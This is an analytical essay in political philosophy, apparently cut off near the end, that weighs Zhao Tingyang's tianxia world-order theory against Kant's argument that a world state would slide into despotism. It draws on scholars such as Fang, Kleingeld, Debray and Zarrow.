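# Does tianxia escape Kant's objection that a world state becomes despotism?

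## What is tianxia, and what is the dispute with Kant?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against a world state in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795; English translation 2012), a short essay on how states might end war. He wrote that if one power absorbed all the others, the result would be a "soulless despotism", followed by anarchy. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, has nonetheless argued for a world order for more than twenty years. He bases it on tianxia (天下), an ancient Chinese term meaning "all under heaven", and holds that such an order could include every people on earth without making them alike.

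### Zhao's project

Zhao published papers on tianxia in Chinese in 2003 and a book, *The Tianxia System*, in 2005. The book became a bestseller in China and set off a long debate there. Zhao (2009), *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)*, published in the journal *Diogenes*, is a compact statement of the theory in English. The fullest version is *All under Heaven: The Tianxia System for a Possible World Order*, published in Chinese in 2016 and in English in 2021. In the interview *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future*, Zhao (2024) described the 2005 book as only an introduction and the 2016 one as "a complete theory".

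Calling the design "complete" may be generous. The historian Peter Zarrow, reviewing the English edition of *All under Heaven*, found "virtually nothing" in it about how to reach the goal and little about what the finished system would look like (Zarrow 2025). Anyone who wants to test the design has to piece it together from Zhao's books, papers, interviews and replies to critics, which are not always consistent.

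They share a complaint about the present. Zhao thinks the world has a deeper problem than the failed states commentators often discuss. It is a failed world, in which most countries have some kind of working government but the world as a whole has none. He does not think the United Nations fills the gap, because states go there to bargain for their own interests and it cannot stop a superpower. In the 2009 paper Zhao called it "an agora without a polis", meaning a public square with no city around it.

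### The three senses of the word

In Zhao's reading of the ancient texts, tianxia has three senses. It means the land, or everything beneath the sky. It also means the "hearts" of all peoples (*minxin*), which he explains as a common choice or general agreement among them. Third, it means a political order that a world institution is responsible for maintaining. Zhao treats these as layers of one thing, and he argues in his 2018 essay *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos* that the world cannot achieve tianxia until the physical, psychological and political realms coincide. He calls the present world a "non-world" because its people have neither the agreement nor the institution.

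The people's hearts matter most for an argument about tyranny, because without their consent, only territory and a government remain, and any successful conqueror can have those. Zhao accepts this in an early English paper, *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept 'All-under-Heaven'* (2006). He quotes the ancient Confucian philosopher Xunzi, who held that enjoying all under heaven means satisfying people by governing well, not taking land from those who have no choice but to give it up. A ruler who seized the whole earth by force would therefore not possess tianxia.

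The definition therefore excludes tyranny, but in practice somebody has to find out whether the peoples consent. In 2006 Zhao thought that carefully observing social trends, and whom people freely choose to follow, would reveal this better than elections, which he regarded as spoilt by money and misled by the media. He later conceded that the idea of the people's heart is as vague as Jean-Jacques Rousseau's "general will", in a discussion at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019 that Zhao, Feger and colleagues published as *Berlin debates*. This vagueness is a problem for Zhao because a ruler who decides privately what the peoples want, and then carries it out in their name, comes close to what Kant meant by a despot.

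### From the Zhou dynasty to a modern proposal

Zhao's historical model is the Zhou dynasty, which came to power around 1046 BC. In Zhao's account, the Zhou were a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people who, with several allies, rebelled against the Shang, a people of more than a million. After winning, they led about a thousand tribes with different cultures, some much larger than their own. They could not hold so many by force, so they set up an arrangement that the others had reason to accept, with a world centre under the Zhou king and sub-states around it that ran most of their own affairs. The "world" here was the part of China that the Zhou knew. The arrangement ended in 221 BC, when the ruler of Qin annexed the other states and made himself the first emperor of a centralized China.

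At the Berlin discussion, Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said that the Zhou had never realized tianxia and that the reality had been more despotic. Zhao replied that he was not writing history. He said the concept of tianxia comes from the Zhou, but the theory is his own invention. That is a reasonable answer, but if the historical record doesn't matter to the theory, Zhao cannot use the centuries of peace he credits to the Zhou as evidence that a modern version would work.

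The modern version, the tianxia system, rests on three principles. Zhao calls them "constitutional concepts", though none is yet an office, a court or a law. *Internalization of the world* means that all nations belong to one shared system, so nobody is an outsider. *Relational rationality* means that reducing mutual hostility comes before maximizing one's exclusive interest. *Confucian improvement* means that one party gains if and only if every other party gains.

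### Kant's three options

Kant starts by comparing states to individuals. People who live side by side without a common law threaten one another even when nobody is fighting, because nothing guarantees that peace will last. They escape this threat by forming a state whose laws bind them all. States also live side by side without a common law, and Kant considers three conditions in which they might find peace.

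One arrangement Kant considers is a world republic. Like individuals before them, states would give up their "lawless savage freedom" and accept public laws backed by force. They would form a state of nations that grew until it included everyone. Kant thinks reason supports this arrangement, but that existing states do not want it and reject in practice what is correct in theory. He also finds a difficulty in the idea itself. A state consists of a superior who makes the laws and a people who obey them, so several peoples inside one state would amount to one people, but the problem was how *separate* peoples could live together under law.

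Universal monarchy would also put the world under one government, but through one state outgrowing its neighbours and absorbing them. Kant remarks that every state, or its ruler, would like to secure a lasting peace in this way, by ruling the entire world if possible. He speaks of soulless despotism when discussing this outcome, which he considers worse than a world of independent states that might go to war at any time.

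Kant himself recommends a league of free states. Its members would keep their own governments and laws, and the league would have no power to coerce them. Its only purpose would be to protect each member's freedom and prevent war. He imagines the league starting when a powerful and enlightened people forms a republic, by which he means a state where the government that carries out the laws does not also make them. A republic needs its citizens' consent to go to war, and they are likely to be careful because they would have to fight and pay for it. Other states then join this republic, and the league spreads.

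Kant called the league a "negative surrogate" for the world republic and warned that war might break out again at any moment. A translator's note in another English version, Kant (2022), *Toward Perpetual Peace*, explains that the title begins with "Toward" because Kant saw perpetual peace as a condition that states should approach but could not attain.

The world republic and the universal monarchy are both world states, meaning that each is a single authority with supreme coercive power over all peoples. Kant criticizes the monarchy most harshly. Whether his reasons also apply to the republic depends on what he thought would go wrong.

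### Why Zhao rejects the league

Zhao says he trusted Kant's theory of peace for a long time but gave it up because of Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist who predicted that the great conflicts after the Cold War would be clashes between civilizations. Zhao told the Berlin meeting that a Kantian peace works only among states with similar values, religions and political systems, and that the clash of civilizations is a serious problem because it falls outside those conditions. He also objects more generally that a league is still an arrangement between states, each of which views the world in terms of its own interests. In Zarrow's summary, Kant's plan remains an international system and never becomes a world system.

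The complaint about similarity is only partly right about Kant. He wants every state to be a republic, so his scheme does depend on similar political systems, but it does not require a common religion or culture. He expects languages and religions to go on differing, admits that the differences bring hatred and pretexts for war, and hopes that people will come to agree more on principles as culture develops. Zhao could fairly answer that Huntington gives reasons to doubt this hope. But that objection would be about how peoples are likely to behave, and would not show that Kant designed his league for a single civilization.

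Zhao and Kant are closer on the weakness of the league than Zhao's criticism suggests. Both think that a body without powers of enforcement may fail to stop a war. Kant accepts this risk because he thinks even a constant danger of war is better than the fusion of all states under one dominant power. Zhao, however, wanted a world institution that would stand above the nation-states, and in 2009 he attributed the failure to end international conflict to the absence of a "supreme political authority". His proposal is open to Kant's warning because a supreme authority over the whole world sounds very much like the dominant power Kant feared.

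### A Chinese project?

Zhao's version of tianxia is one of several. Around 1900 the reformer Kang Youwei imagined a united world in which states had been abolished, whereas Zhao would keep them. The historian Xu Jilin, in *The New Tianxia*, treats tianxia as a set of universal values that belongs to no one people, and he objects to nationalists who set Chinese values against Western ones. Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why "All Under Heaven" is Wrong*, notes that tianxia also appears in official language, where phrases such as "all under heaven as one family" accompany Xi Jinping's foreign-policy slogans.

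Zhao told an interviewer in 2024 that his own version of tianxia is "a political philosophy, not a political strategy", and that the world does not yet have the conditions for it. The conditions he listed are demanding: the development of artificial intelligence, new energy sources such as controlled fusion, a single currency, a single world tax rate and significant changes in the political systems of individual countries.

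Many critics suspect that the theory serves Chinese dominance. In *Tianxia*, his published exchange with Zhao, the French political philosopher Régis Debray asked whether a Pax Sinica, a peace on Chinese terms, was about to replace the American one. Hopwood-Phillips dismisses tianxia writing as "a polemical apologia for Chinese exceptionalism". Zhao calls the fear of a China-centred system "completely unfounded". He told Debray that tianxia would have no place for a king, because "the system itself is king". Zarrow, who is sceptical of much else in the book, agrees that the charge of providing cover for Chinese expansion fits some writers on tianxia but not Zhao.

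Zhao's intentions, however, cannot settle the dispute with Kant. In the 2006 paper, Zhao wrote that no rule of tianxia bars any nation from taking charge of the whole. That answers the objection that tianxia favours China, but whichever nation took charge would still govern everyone. Kant worried about government on that scale, and his concern would apply equally to American, Brazilian or Chinese officials. The dispute therefore depends on whether the design would work whoever ran it. In the same exchange, Debray asked which supreme court would enforce a global constitution, who would nominate its members and where the capital would be. A world order would need answers to these questions even if China had no part in running it.

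## Why did Kant think a world state would become despotic?

Kant gave his warning in 1793 and again in 1795, each time in one long sentence that he did not explain. His reasons are scattered across other essays, and scholars still disagree about whether he was warning against every world state or only against one created by conquest. The answer matters for tianxia because Zhao wants a world order that peoples accept freely.

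### The two passages

The earlier passage comes from the third part of the essay usually called *Theory and Practice* (8:310, the volume and page in the standard German edition). Kant argues there that constant wars must drive states into a "cosmopolitan constitution", even against their will, just as violence drives individuals to accept public law. But he adds that if universal peace of this kind endangers freedom even more than war does, by leading to "the most fearful despotism", the same pressure must instead push states into a federation with an agreed law of nations and no single head.

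Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, draws attention to Kant's word "if". Kant claims only that a world state runs a greater risk of becoming despotic, not that it must. As evidence, he says that despotism has arisen "more than once with states that have grown too large", but he names no examples. Large states have usually grown by conquest, so the remark does not settle whether size or conquest made them despotic.

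In the better-known passage, from *Perpetual Peace* (8:367), Kant says that international law presupposes many independent neighbouring states. He prefers this arrangement, despite the danger of war, to a universal monarchy formed "by one power overgrowing the rest", because "laws progressively lose their vigor" as the range of government expands. Soulless despotism then destroys "the seed of good" and finally decays into anarchy.

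As a state expands and its laws grow weaker, it can become despotic rather than simply leave people alone, if despotism means rule by somebody's private will. Such rule need not be strong or efficient. When a law loses its force in a remote province, whoever holds power there can decide cases as he likes. Kant does not spell out this step, but it fits the definition of despotism he gives earlier in the same essay.

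Kant doesn't explain how despotism turns into anarchy either, but the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) suggests a mechanism. He writes there that a state of nations covering too vast a territory could no longer govern or protect its members, and that if several such bodies formed, they would go to war with one another again. People would then have given up their freedom without getting a lasting peace.

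The phrase "universal monarchy" need not refer to a world king. Fang cites the historian Franz Bosbach, who found that it meant a supreme power in Europe that claimed the right to intervene in every state's affairs. Fang concludes that Kant's warning covers any supreme power over the world, whoever holds it. If Fang is right, Zhao's assurance to Debray that tianxia would have no king does not answer Kant's objection.

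### Kant's definition of despotism

Kant classifies states by who holds supreme power, whether a single person, a nobility or the whole people, and by how they govern. He recognizes only two ways of governing, republican and despotic. Republics separate making laws from carrying them out. A despot carries out laws he has made himself, and so treats the public will as his private will. A monarchy can therefore be republican, and a democracy can be despotic.

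Separating the power to make laws from the power to apply them makes the laws more stable. A ruler who holds both powers can change the laws whenever they get in his way, so his subjects never know what will be required of them. If he has to leave the work of applying them to officials, he must give those officials rules to follow, and the rules take on a fixed public form. Fang uses this to explain Kant's claim that democracy "in the strict sense of the word" is necessarily a despotism. Kant was thinking of ancient democracies, where the citizens who made the laws also applied them directly to individuals. A king cannot do everything himself, so he is more likely to govern through published rules.

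Kant did not think good rulers could make up for a bad constitution. In a footnote to *Perpetual Peace*, he asks who ever ruled better than the Roman emperors Titus and Marcus Aurelius. Yet Titus left the empire to Domitian and Marcus Aurelius left it to Commodus, both already known to be unfit. Kant thought a good constitution would have kept these successors from power.

Published laws can still be oppressive, so Kant also requires their content to be something a whole people could agree to. *Theory and Practice* gives the example of a war tax. If everyone pays in proportion, subjects cannot call the tax unjust just because it is heavy or because they think the war unnecessary. But if the government burdens some landowners and exempts others of the same class, the tax is unjust, since a whole people could never agree to it.

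Fang derives two levels of despotism from these two standards. At the more basic level, a state has no *public will*, meaning that the ruler's decisions take the place of laws with a fixed public form. At the second level, a state has such laws and a separate executive to apply them, but it lacks a *general will* because the laws serve somebody's particular interest and not everyone could rationally accept them. A kingdom whose ministers faithfully applied a published law exempting nobles from tax would be despotic only at the second level.

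The distinction helps explain an apparent contradiction in Kant. In 1795 he thought democracy was the form of state least able to reform itself into a republic, but in 1797 he called rule by one person the most dangerous form for a people. Fang thinks Kant was discussing states without separated powers in 1795, whereas in 1797 he took the separation for granted and asked who should make the laws.

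A world state could be despotic on either level. Its laws might mean different things in the capital and the provinces, or its legal code might be exact and uniform but written to benefit the state's strongest member.

### Ruling people for their own good

Kant thought a government could be despotic without being cruel. He imagines one that treats its subjects as a father treats young children who cannot tell what is good for them. They would have to wait for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy, and only his kindness would make him want them to be happy. In the translation that Fang quotes, Kant calls this "the greatest despotism thinkable".

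Kant ranks a kindly paternal government below one that robs and kills because paternal rule cancels the whole freedom of its subjects and leaves them with no rights. Even if they are comfortable, everything they have is a favour, and they have no ground for complaint if the favours stop. Fang adds that such a government would keep people from learning to think for themselves about politics, which is how Kant expected bad governments to improve.

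Kant also thinks happiness is useless as a basis for law. People disagree about what it consists of and change their minds as circumstances change, so no fixed principle follows from it. He instead derives a principle from freedom, which is that everyone may seek happiness in his own way as long as he leaves others the same freedom under a general law. A sovereign who insists on making people happy as he thinks best becomes a despot, and the people become rebels because they will not give up seeking happiness in their own way.

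Kant still allows a government to promote prosperity, for example by restricting imports, because a state needs prosperous people to remain stable and to resist its external enemies. A world state would have no external enemies, so only the first reason for managing people's welfare would remain.

For his theory of tianxia, Zhao took from Xunzi the idea that a ruler possesses all under heaven by satisfying people through good government. By Kant's standard, a world government could satisfy everybody and still be despotic if people had no rights against it.

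Zhao could reply that Kant does not insist on actual consent either. Kant tells us to regard a law as just if a people *could* agree to it, even if they would probably refuse when asked. But Kant's legislator only has to work out whether a law is compatible with everyone's equal rights, which Kant thinks reason can settle in advance. Zhao's ruler has to discover what the peoples of the world want, and for that he must rely on observation. Because he may get it wrong, he needs people who are free to tell him so.

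### What restrains a ruler in an ordinary state

Kant does not trust anyone with supreme power. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), he writes that human beings need a master because they misuse their freedom towards one another, but that the master must also be a human being who needs a master. He calls this the most difficult problem of all. Still, he expects existing states, even monarchies, to reform themselves gradually. Fang asks why Kant did not hope for the same from a world state, and looks for the conditions that make reform possible in an ordinary state.

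Public criticism is the most important check on a ruler in Kant's account. He denies subjects any right to rebel, even against a tyrant. He argues that if the people and the ruler disagreed about whether the ruler had broken the constitution, someone above both would have to decide, and that person would then be the real head of state. But the people keep "freedom of the pen", which Kant calls their only safeguard. Citizens must be able to say publicly that a law is unjust. Kant thinks the ruler should welcome this, because rulers can make mistakes and cannot correct those they never hear about.

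Criticism has little effect unless many people take part. Fang explains that a ruler will hesitate to announce an unjust law if he foresees general opposition, but he can foresee it only if the public has spoken up before. Kant expects people to join in "partly out of love of honour, partly out of well-understood self-interest" rather than out of virtue, and as they argue they come to understand how public affairs affect them. A parliament cannot replace public criticism, because representatives may neglect their duty or abuse their power. Kant treats persistent failure of this sort as a sign that the people themselves have become corrupt.

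Rival states provide another restraint. A ruler who wants to be strong abroad needs a rich country, and Kant believed that people would not start enterprises that produce wealth unless they were free. Fear of neighbouring states therefore makes rulers allow their subjects some liberty. In *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), Kant called the danger of war "the sole thing that moderates despotism". He had already argued that a state that restricts civil freedom harms its own trade and loses influence over other states. In Fang's reconstruction, the liberty that trade requires also allows people to educate themselves and press for reform. The rulers of a world state would have no neighbours to fear, so they would lack this reason to leave people free.

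Some of Kant's own views count against this argument. The Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld points out in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that he also believed war and the threat of war reduce citizens' freedom and use up money that could pay for education. A foreign threat may persuade a ruler to give merchants more freedom, but he can also use it as an excuse to silence his critics.

Kant's league raises a further difficulty, because it aims to remove the danger of war and would remove this restraint if it succeeded. In 1786 he accepted that consequence and wrote that everlasting peace would be good for humanity only once its culture was complete. *Perpetual Peace* contains a better answer, which distinguishes two kinds of peace. The peace of despotism, which Kant compares to a graveyard, comes from weakening every force. In the other kind, vigorous forces compete and balance one another. States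 in a league can stop fighting and still compete for trade, but a world state has no other state to compete with.

Distance weakens public criticism too. Kant remarked in his lectures on ethics that a friend of all humanity spreads his affection so widely that he loses his attachment to particular people. Fang thinks people in a world state would lose interest in politics in a similar way. Most would live far from those in power, and laws for the whole globe would be so abstract that few people could tell how they were affected. A few intellectuals might keep criticizing the ruler, but he could safely ignore them if they had no public support. He could quietly change the system's basic principles, and people harmed by the changes would struggle to challenge them case by case.

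Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, hoped people would learn to care about public affairs by running their own townships. Fang doubts that this would keep a world state from becoming despotic. In Kant's theory, local governments have only the powers the sovereign grants them, and citizens who correct their town council have done nothing about an injustice committed by the sovereign. Fang's argument depends on Kant's view of sovereignty, so it would be weaker against a world order whose sub-states held powers that the centre could not take back.

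Kant writes as if nature had arranged differences of language and religion to keep any one ruler from taking over the whole world. These differences make it harder for a ruler to absorb other peoples, and so help to preserve the rival states that keep him in check, though they do not stop him from mistreating his own subjects.

### Every world state, or only a conquest?

In 2004 Kleingeld argued that most readers had misunderstood Kant's warning. In her view, he objects to forcing states into a union, and the "universal monarchy" he fears is an empire in which one state has absorbed the rest. She reads him as saying that reason demands that states voluntarily join a federation with coercive powers, and that the league is a first step towards it.

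Kleingeld's argument rests on a difference between individuals and states. Individuals who live without a state have no law, so Kant thinks they gain something even if others force them into a bad state. States already have laws. If the strongest state could compel the others to join a federation, it would set the terms, and it might destroy republican institutions that citizens elsewhere had built. Kleingeld thinks Kant also has a deeper objection, which is that compulsion overrides the citizens' right to decide for themselves. This applies even when the federation is just and the state outside it is a tyranny. Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, compares it to a policy of ending abusive marriages by assigning the victim a new and better spouse, when the victim wanted to leave the old marriage but had not agreed to the new one.

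If Kleingeld is right, a tianxia that peoples joined freely would escape Kant's objection, provided that their citizens kept their lawful freedom. Zhao's definition excludes a ruler who takes the earth by force, so he and Kant would agree in rejecting conquest. That leaves open whether the citizens chose to join or their governments chose for them. Fang reports that the philosopher Arthur Ripstein reads the fear of soulless despotism as a rejection of colonialism. On that reading, tianxia would also escape the objection as long as no people used it to colonize another.

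The Hong Kong philosophers 婁 and 劉 (2022) argue in *從自由之實現到世界政府* ("From the Realization of Freedom to World Government") that Kant rejects an autocratic world state but accepts a republican one with a separate legislature, executive and judiciary. They are answering the American philosopher John Rawls, who cited the 1795 passage to show that Kant wanted only a league. They add that Kant's world republic is an ideal to guide reform, which people can approach but never fully achieve. On this reading, Zhao would need to show more than free consent. He would also have to show that his world institution could not write the laws, carry them out and judge disputes about them all by itself.

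Fang thinks neither conquest nor autocracy is the main reason Kant expected a world state to become despotic. Kant accepted that most states began in violence but did not regard them all as despotic for that reason, because despotism depends on how a state governs now. The two passages give Fang some support. In 1793 Kant mentions states that have grown too large, and in 1795 he attributes the danger to the expanding range of government. Both passages concern size, and a voluntary union of the whole earth would be just as large as a conquered one.

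There is also evidence for Kleingeld's interpretation, though neither interpretation fits everything Kant wrote. The 1795 sentence is explicitly about one power outgrowing the others, and it would be odd for Kant to keep saying that reason demands a state of states if he thought any such state would destroy freedom. Kleingeld acknowledges elsewhere that Kant worried about size, but she describes him as worrying that a very large state of states could not protect its members.

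Fang also rejects two explanations that, like his own, find the danger in the world state itself. B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, who wrote a commentary on Kant's legal philosophy, argue that a single world state is despotic because it ignores the differences among its peoples and tends to eliminate cultural diversity. Fang replies that by "a people" Kant means citizens who live under common laws, whatever their culture, and that Kant never thought a state needed a uniform culture. Kleingeld reads the word the same way. If Byrd and Hruschka are right, though, the case for tianxia depends on Zhao's promise that peoples can live in harmony without becoming alike.

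The political theorist Ingeborg Maus thinks Kant was concerned with how much territory a democracy can cover. Fang answers that Kant did not see democracy as the opposite of despotism or as a complete cure for it. Maus's interpretation would be awkward for Zhao because tianxia would cover the whole earth whatever its constitution. He would need to keep the important decisions in units small enough for people to govern themselves.

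Fang's own conclusion is the hardest on tianxia. He holds that even a world state "established voluntarily and organised in a republican way" is undesirable in practice, because it would lack both rivals and a public able to restrain its rulers. A well-drafted constitution would not be enough to prevent despotism, since a state can slide back into it when its people no longer have the courage or ability to object.

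Kant's stated reason in 1795 is that laws lose their vigour, and he mentions neither public debate nor competition in that sentence. Fang has to take these ideas from Kant's other works, some written about ten years earlier. Still, Fang's version of the objection is the one a defender of tianxia most needs to answer, because a peaceful and voluntary founding does not resolve it.

### Did Kant know too little history?

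Zhao might also say that Kant's fears are out of date. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks Kant generalized from limited historical experience, and so does Thomas Pogge, a political philosopher who would spread sovereignty over several levels of government. Kant wrote when most news travelled by horse or ship. It was reasonable then to doubt that one government could enforce its laws across the globe, or that peoples with different languages and religions could share a government.

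Fang agrees that technology can largely solve the problem of governing at a distance. But he thinks Kant's arguments about distance show only why a world state seemed impossible, and that Kant had other reasons for thinking it undesirable. Faster communication lets citizens follow what a distant government is doing but does not make them want to. Governments, however, have both the motive and the resources to use new technology for control. On this account, technical progress could make a world state more dangerous by removing the inefficiency that used to limit it.

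Habermas is more hopeful about a world public, pointing to Kant's remark that a violation of right in one place is felt everywhere. Fang replies that Kant was describing a league, in which public opinion may help to prevent wars, and that restraining a world government would require a far stronger public. He also quotes Habermas's admission that there was "not yet a global public sphere". Habermas wrote this in the 1990s, before social media, so it is weak evidence about the present.

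Fang's other evidence is a 2020 review of research on municipalities, which he cites for the finding that people participate less in politics as their community gets bigger. We may learn little about how a large country differs from the world by comparing villages with cities. Size alone evidently does not stop people from taking part in politics, since India now has more inhabitants than the whole world had in Kant's day, and Indians still argue about national politics and vote governments out.

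India does have rivals, however, and Kant's argument about rivalry has aged better. Modern communications may carry laws and arguments across any distance, but if competition between states does restrain rulers, a world state would still lack that restraint because it would have no rivals.

### The five conditions

The list below combines points from several of Kant's works about what keeps a ruler from becoming a despot. Kant never made such a list himself, and he does not claim that every free state must satisfy all five conditions. Many states have reformed themselves while lacking one or more. He feared that a world state would weaken or lose several at once, so a tianxia system would have to preserve them or find something else that serves the same purpose.

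1. *Separated powers.* The people who carry out the laws do not make them, so a ruler cannot change the rules to suit the case in front of him. A world state could write this into its constitution. Keeping to it would depend largely on the other conditions.
2. *Free public criticism.* People may say openly that a law is unjust, and enough of them care to do so that the ruler has to listen. A world state could grant the freedom but could not guarantee the interest.
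3. *Outside pressure.* The state has rivals and will lose wealth and influence to them if it oppresses its own people. A world state lacks such rivals by definition, although Kant's own remarks about war show that rivalry can harm freedom as well as protect it.
4. *Law that keeps its force at a distance.* The same public rules bind officials in the remotest district and in the capital. Kant gives the loss of this condition as his reason in 1795, and it is also the one that modern technology has done most to secure.
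5. *Separate peoples.* Peoples keep their own laws, languages and religions, which makes it harder for one government to absorb them all. Scholars disagree most about this condition. Byrd and Hruschka think that the loss of cultural variety is itself part of the despotism, while for Fang the danger would remain even if every culture survived.

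## Is tianxia a world state at all?

Kant's objection is to a world state, so the simplest way for Zhao to escape it is to deny that tianxia is one. At the 2019 discussion in Berlin, he said he did not want to create a world state, only to add a new layer of order above existing states. If that distinction holds, he can accept everything Kant said about world states and keep his own proposal.

### A world is not a large country

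Classical Chinese has a separate word for a state, *guo* (國). Zhao noted in 2006 that the oldest form of the character meant a city under military guard, and that writers later added a wall or border around it. Tianxia includes everything, so unlike a *guo* it has nothing outside it. Zhao holds that tianxia means "an institutional world" rather than a country.

Existing states would survive under tianxia. Zarrow describes the arrangement in *All under Heaven* as two kinds of sovereignty within one system. States keep their national sovereignty, but a "world sovereignty" limits it wherever a question affects all humanity. Zhao described the system similarly in the Berlin debates to the philosopher Robin Celikates, who had compared tianxia with Western proposals for a world government, parliament and court. Zhao said the tianxia system would deal with global problems, and each state would still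 decide its domestic affairs.

Zhao's remark to Debray that "the system itself is king" is part of the same defence, since it means that rules would govern rather than any person or nation. In the same exchange, Zhao compared tianxia's centre to the Swiss federal government in Bern, which he called "essentially a coordination point". Its presidency rotates and has so little power that some Swiss citizens cannot name the president.

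Switzerland shows that a centre can last a long time without absorbing the communities beneath it, even when they speak four languages. But Switzerland is a state. Federal law overrides cantonal law, and the federal government has an army and levies taxes. Every canton's constitution needs its approval, and it may intervene if a canton cannot keep order. The president is obscure because seven ministers govern jointly and take one-year turns as president, so this obscurity doesn't show that the federal government is weak.

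Keeping the nation-states also does less than Zhao supposes to show that tianxia is not a world state. It distinguishes his proposal from Kang Youwei's, which would have abolished them, but not from Kant's world republic, which was to be a state of nations. An authority that stands above states and binds them is one of the arrangements Kant discussed, even if national governments continue under it.

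The political theorist Yang (2017), in *Schmitt的思想是否可構成對普世帝國的批判* ("Can Schmitt's Thought Provide a Critique of Universal Empire?"), sorts plans for perpetual peace by how they were meant to work. Some, such as Dante's, put one government above all rulers to settle their quarrels. Others, such as Kant's league, have states bind themselves to one another by treaty. Yang calls any plan for a government above the states a universal empire, whether its author speaks of an empire, a monarchy or a world republic, and he counts tianxia as one.

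Zarrow reaches a similar conclusion from history. He writes that not every Chinese state claimed to rule all under heaven, but every such claim had a state behind it. The emperors liked to quote the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who said that heaven does not have two suns and the people do not have two kings. Zhao can answer, as he did in Berlin, that his theory does not depend on the history, but then he cannot rely on the ancient vocabulary either. Whatever *guo* meant under the Zhou, a modern institution is a world state if it has supreme power to make all peoples obey.

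### The powers of the centre

Zhao gave his fullest list of powers in 2009, when he described the Zhou "world government", as he called it. It was in charge of universal laws and institutions and settled conflicts between sub-states. It controlled shared resources such as rivers, lakes and minerals. It examined each sub-state's political legitimacy before recognizing it, and then continued to supervise social and political conditions there. If a sub-state broke universal law, the world government led a punitive expedition against it, with an army larger than any single sub-state's. Sub-states owed the world government contributions in proportion to their production and natural resources, and had to help with disasters and water control. They ran their own economies, cultures and customs.

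His 2006 paper gives a milder version, in which the centre recognized the sub-states but interfered only if one declared war on another. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because a government that supervises social conditions in its sub-states will find reasons to interfere long before anyone declares war.

On the 2009 account, the Zhou centre was, at least formally, a world state within the world it knew. Its right of recognition, backed by expeditions, gave it final authority over who could rule each people. This was a universal monarchy in Fang's broad sense of the phrase.

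However, Zhao reports these powers as history, so it would be unfair to treat them as his programme. He wrote in the same paper that the ancient design is too old to apply unchanged. In Berlin he said one of his aims was to remove the old theory's hierarchy and the dominance of its centre. His proposals for the present are vaguer, and he has made them piecemeal. In a short statement in *Debating China's Future*, Zhao (2008) called for "world control over common spaces and resources" and mentioned energy, food, water, the environment and weapons of mass destruction. By 2019 his list also included the internet, artificial intelligence, genetic technology, global finance, and human rights and duties.

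| | The Zhou centre, as Zhao describes it | A modern centre, as Zhao proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Universal laws and institutions | A world constitution, with institutions to carry it out |
| Resources | Rivers, lakes, minerals | Energy, food, water, the environment |
| Member governments | The centre recognizes and supervises them | States decide their domestic affairs, but in 2006 Zhao also wanted a world institution to confirm the legitimacy of local government |
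| Force | Punitive expeditions | World control of weapons of mass destruction, with enforcement left open |

The modern centre would give up many powers, but it might keep the power to recognise governments as legitimate. In his 2006 account of tianxia as a pattern for a future order, Zhao described a world institution responsible for confirming the political legitimacy "of world governance as well as local governance". He later promised to leave domestic affairs to the states, which would rule out judging their governments' legitimacy unless that counts as a question for the whole world.

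Zhao wants a powerful world body. He complained in 2009 that the United Nations lacks "substantial power to govern the world". In Berlin he said the UN was not a higher system at all, because its power does not exceed that of the nation-states. Zhang Feng, then an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reviewed two of Zhao's Chinese books in *The Tianxia System* (2010) and concluded that the institution Zhao insists on is in effect a world government.

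A reviewer of Zhao's short English book *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* disagrees, writing in the Asian Review of Books that Zhao proposes "governance, not government". On this reading, tianxia can only develop by itself, as people come to feel that they belong to one world. The reviewer points out that nobody expects Sussex to go to war with Kent, because both have long shared an English identity. But the two counties were once separate kingdoms, and they have also been under the same crown for about a thousand years. Their shared identity may be a result of common government, in which case it is a poor argument for doing without a world government.

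### Who would hold it together?

Debray thinks a tianxia without a ruling power is impossible. Any federation, he argues, needs a federator, a central power that creates it: "There can be no unity without a unifying, dominating force." He compares this power to a conductor who makes sure everyone plays from the same score. He makes the same point with his practical questions about the supreme court, its judges and the capital, and he also asks which language a global constitution would use. The choice could not be neutral, because lawyers and officials who grew up speaking that language would have an advantage in every dispute about what the constitution meant.

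Debray assumes that nation-states would disappear, which Zhao denies. Debray's rule about federators is also too strong if it means that one dominant state must create every union. No single state imposed the American constitution on the other twelve. Switzerland is a more awkward case for Zhao, because a coalition served as the federator there and used force. In 1847 a majority of the cantons sent an army against seven Catholic cantons that had formed their own alliance, and the federal constitution followed a year later. Zhao asked in 2008 who would "underwrite" a system that rejects the idea of a chosen state. He said only that China would seek no more than to be a part of it.

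A union that nobody imposed would still have to survive the first serious dispute among its members. Luise Müller, of the Technical University of Dresden, raised this problem in Berlin with an example from Rousseau. Several people go hunting. Each can catch a hare alone, but they can catch a stag only if they all work together.

Cooperation is difficult even among people who wish each other no harm. Suppose two hunters each value half a stag at 3 and a hare at 1, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing. If the chance that the other will stay at his post is *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* on average, so it beats a certain hare only when *p* is greater than one third. Both would prefer the stag, but if each thinks the chance is lower than that, both will chase hares. The stag is a Confucian improvement in Zhao's sense, since neither hunter gets his half unless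 the other does too. Müller wanted to know what would make the hunters confident enough to wait.

She suggested that a central authority could punish anyone who deserted, or that people might cooperate out of altruism. She also suggested that central control might be necessary at first and give way to altruism later, or that the parties might come to cooperate without either.

Zhao supports the last of these with a theoretical argument he calls the imitation test. He imagines players who pursue their own interests and copy any strategy that works for somebody else. A hostile strategy stops working once everyone has copied it, because everyone suffers retaliation. Only a strategy that puts coexistence first keeps benefiting players when everyone uses it, so he considers it the only rational one.

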